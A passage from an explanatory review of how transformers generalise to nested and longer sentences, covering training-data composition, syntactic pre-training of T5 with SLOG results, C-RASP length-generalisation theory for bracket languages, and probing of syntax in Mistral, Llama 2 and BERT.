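- With centre-embedded statements added instead, the models strongly favoured the English rule.

Qin and colleagues' explanation is that nearby words are enough to predict the verb in a right-branching sentence, but when relative clauses of varying length separate the verb from its subject, tracking the clauses becomes more efficient. The model then seems to apply what it learned from one task to the other.

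In a second experiment, models changed past-tense sentences such as *My zebra behind the peacocks smiled* to the present, which requires choosing between *smiles* and *smile*. Qin and colleagues varied the share of training sentences with a centre-embedded relative clause while keeping the total number of training sentences the same. With a share of 5 per cent, most models scored below chance on new sentences with a prepositional phrase and near chance on those with a relative clause. As the share rose to 50 per cent, most models came to succeed on both.

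The variety of tree structures in the training data matters as well as the share. When 50,000 centre-embedded statements had fewer than five different tree structures, the models applied the English rule to those structures but couldn't extend it to others. With 5 to 20 structures, their accuracy on new ones often swung up and down during training. With 50 or more, they reliably settled on the English rule. A tester who generates all the training sentences from one or two patterns could therefore cause the failure they later observe.

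These tests use new structures rather than longer or deeper sentences, so they don't show that training on centre-embedded sentences would help a model go from depth 2 to depth 5. They show that a network can generalise hierarchically without a recursive rule built into it. They also suggest a more convincing correction than adding the tested structure to the task itself, which can let a model succeed without generalising.

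### Pre-training on syntactic transformations

A model may also have learned a good deal about grammar without being able to use it for a given task. *Strengthening Structural Inductive Biases by Pre-training to Perform Syntactic Transformations* tests this idea with T5. The paper adds a stage between T5's original training and its training on logical forms, in which the model is trained to rearrange sentences.

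A parser analysed 2.1 million sentences from the web to find which word depends on which. A program then generated two random instructions for each sentence. For *Mary saw a cat*, an instruction might be to put the object first, giving *a cat Mary saw*, or to put it in labelled brackets, giving *Mary saw ( obj a cat )*. T5 received the sentence and the instructions but not the parser's analysis, so it had to identify which words formed the object.

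The full version of this practice could apply a different operation to each grammatical relation, while the simple version applied the same one throughout the sentence. A third model practised writing out the parser's analysis. The table gives accuracy on SLOG, in the notation without variables, averaged over ten seeds.

| SLOG test | T5 | Practice in parsing | Simple version | Full version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
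| Centre embedding, depth 5 or more | 8.9% | 11.5% | 22.7% | 17.3% |
| Relative clause on the subject | 70.4% | 69.1% | 88.4% | 89.4% |
| Relative clause with an indirect-object gap | 62.9% | 73.8% | 11.7% | 16.5% |
| All 17 tests | 77.6% | 78.3% | 78.8% | 79.3% |

On deep centre embedding, the full version scored 8 points higher than T5 and the simple version 14 points higher. The parsed sentences contained no centre embedding of depth 2 or more, so the models can't have learned these structures from parsing practice. That practice added less than 3 points, which supports the idea that T5 struggled more because it failed to use its grammatical knowledge than because it lacked it.

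The overall improvement is modest and smaller than the variation between seeds. Even the best version failed on more than three quarters of the deep sentences, and both versions did far worse than T5 on relative clauses with an indirect-object gap, such as *that Emma gave a cake to*.

Output length may also help explain why the simple version did better on deep sentences. Formulas for these sentences are long, and the full version's practice excluded outputs of 180 or more tokens, while the simple version's had no limit. Length can't be the whole explanation, because the parsing practice had no limit either and helped much less.

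### Which tasks transformers can learn at every length

If a model still fails after all these corrections, transformers may be unable to learn to do the task at every length. The theorems about hard and soft attention concern what a transformer can represent. More recently, theorists have tried to predict what it will learn from short examples.

The starting point was the RASP-L conjecture, in which Hattie Zhou and colleagues proposed that transformers tend to generalise to longer inputs on exactly those tasks that a short RASP-L program can solve. RASP-L is a version of RASP (the language of Bruns's program for ReCOGS) that restricts the use of positions. However, nobody had fully defined RASP-L, so it was hard to prove that a task had no such program.

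Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, replaced it with C-RASP, a precisely defined language based on counting. A C-RASP program can count how many earlier positions meet a condition, then add, subtract and compare the counts. For example, Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, give a program for brackets of one type nested at most four deep. It works as follows:

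1. At each symbol, subtract the number of closing brackets so far from the number of opening ones.
2. Check that the result is between 0 and 4.
3. Check that this was also true at every earlier symbol.
4. At the end of the string, check that the two numbers are equal.

Without the upper limit in step 2, the program handles one bracket type at any depth. With two types and unlimited depth, no C-RASP program works. This follows from a theorem by Huang and colleagues. In any transformer their guarantee covers, the information passed from the first half of a string of length 2*N* to the second half must fit into about *C* log *N* bits, where *C* doesn't depend on *N*. But *N* opening brackets of two types can form 2ᴺ different sequences, so if they fill the first half, closing them correctly takes *N* bits. For long enough strings, *N* exceeds *C* log *N*, whatever the value of *C*.

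The guarantee concerns an idealised learner. For each length *n*, the learner considers all transformers that match the correct behaviour on every input up to length *n*/2 and picks one that is nearly the simplest, by a measure that penalises extra layers, large weights, high precision and attention between distant positions. If a suitable C-RASP program exists, the chosen transformer is also right on all inputs of length *n*/2 to *n* once *n* is large enough. The proof works because only finitely many algorithms are simple enough for the learner to choose, and each wrong one eventually fails on some training input.

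Unlike this setup, real training uses a sample of the inputs, may not fit them perfectly, and doesn't explicitly minimise that measure of complexity. The guarantee covers only absolute positional encodings with random offsets and models without positional encodings. It also doesn't prove that a model must fail at twice its training length on a task that has no program.

The theory has nevertheless predicted results quite well. Huang and colleagues trained transformers on lengths up to 50 and tested them on lengths up to 150. Among 17 simple formal languages, the models generalised on the 13 for which the researchers had found a program and failed on the four for which they had proved none exists. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) reports the same division for 50 more complex languages, with training lengths up to 200. *Born a Transformer -- Always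 a Transformer?* (2025) treats C-RASP with positions as a more precise guide than theories of what transformers can represent, because transformers fail to generalise on many tasks that they can represent in principle.

The predictions are less successful for nesting. The next table compares them with the results of the October 2026 experiment, in which the limit on nesting was four.

| Bracket types | Nesting | C-RASP prediction | Trained to size 32, tested to 256 |
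|---|---|---|---|
| One | Limited | Generalises | Failed |
| One | Unlimited | Generalises | One run in 135 succeeded |
| Two | Limited | Generalises | Failed |
| Two | Unlimited | Fails | Failed |

C-RASP matched 13 of the 16 outcomes in that experiment, more than any of the six other theories tested. But two of its three misses were on brackets with limited nesting, the case most like English. The program for a single bracket type is very short, so program length can't be the reason. The limit itself may be hard to learn. A transformer that averages the brackets so far gets the depth divided by the position, so the value for four open brackets changes at every symbol, while the value for no open brackets is always zero. Yao's transformers did manage limited nesting with eight bracket types, but they only had to generalise to twice their training length, and their encoding suited the task.

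Nested sentences that mix singular and plural nouns correspond to strings with two types of bracket. The theory therefore predicts that no fixed transformer will generalise to such sentences at unlimited depth, but it gives no reason to expect failure at the depths people use.

The guarantee also doesn't cover generalisation to greater depth. The learner sees every input up to length *n*/2, so as the training strings get longer they also get deeper. But if a tester keeps the depth at 2 while adding length, a rule that stops at depth 2 fits all the training data, and the guarantee may lead the learner to that rule. The data again fail to determine which rule is learned, and a better theory of length wouldn't change that.

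The guarantee also doesn't include a sufficient length for the training strings. Yang and colleagues proved that no algorithm can calculate one from the size of the program if programs can count positions selected using another count. The bracket program is of this kind, because step 3 uses the results of step 2. Particular tasks can still have a known bound on the length needed. Yang and colleagues also found a general bound for transformers with fixed precision throughout, but it grows exponentially with program size.

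*Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a related result to explain an apparent counterexample. Transformers fail to learn whether a string has an even number of *a*s, even when it has at most about 50, although a C-RASP program exists for any such limit. The program must list each even number, so it grows with the limit, and the number of training examples needed may grow exponentially with the program's size. That bound covers only two restricted kinds of program, and neither can handle brackets, even when each is closed immediately, as in ()(). *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes an extension, C\*-RASP, whose guarantee also covers growing vocabularies but again assumes an idealised learner.

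A tester can use C-RASP to judge whether a failure is surprising, but not to decide how much training data would have been enough.

### Reading the structure inside a model

Researchers can also look for the cause inside the network by using a probe, a small program trained to read some piece of information from the network's internal numbers. Diego-Simón and colleagues tested probes that measure distances between words. They trained each probe to place two words close together if the words are close together in the sentence's syntax tree, then rebuilt the tree from these distances.

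The probes were trained on ordinary web text, using the sixteenth layer of three transformers: Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and BERT-large. The rebuilt trees were then checked to see whether they linked each subject to its verb in 80,000 constructed sentences. The nested sentences had depths of 1 to 3.

On centre-embedded sentences, accuracy was higher for the inner clauses than for the outer ones. In *The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves*, the innermost subject and verb are next to each other, and the probes tended to link neighbouring words. For this pair, the model's raw numbers gave results as good as the probe's. Linking the pair is therefore not evidence that a model has represented three levels of structure, and the higher accuracy on inner clauses doesn't mean that the models represent deep clauses better.

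The failures are just as hard to interpret. Accuracy fell by about 40 percentage points when the subject and verb were just three words apart, with only adverbs between them. When a single prepositional phrase separated them, as in *The keys to the cabinet are big*, wrong trees outnumbered right ones. Language models generally choose the correct verb in such sentences, so the information must be somewhere in the network.

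Nouns that matched in number caused more errors than nouns that differed, the opposite of what happens in agreement tests. This is plausibly because the probe has to identify which noun belongs to the verb, and a difference in number helps rule one out.

Diego-Simón and colleagues list several possible sources of the errors. One is that most links in the probes' training data connect neighbouring words. The models might also encode syntax in a form that a linear probe can't read, or they might not represent it accurately. A structure may therefore be present even when a probe fails to find it, and finding it doesn't show that the model uses it.

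Changing the network gives better evidence of what it uses. *Strengthening Structural Inductive Biases* identified attention heads (separate attention operations within a layer) that looked up the instruction for a particular grammatical relation. On ten new artificial tasks, blocking the relevant heads' access to the instructions lowered accuracy by 30 percentage points on average, while blocking randomly chosen heads of this type lowered it by less than one point. The model clearly relied on the relevant heads for these tasks, but the paper didn't repeat the test on centre-embedded sentences, so we don't know whether those heads also explain the improvement at depth 5 and beyond.
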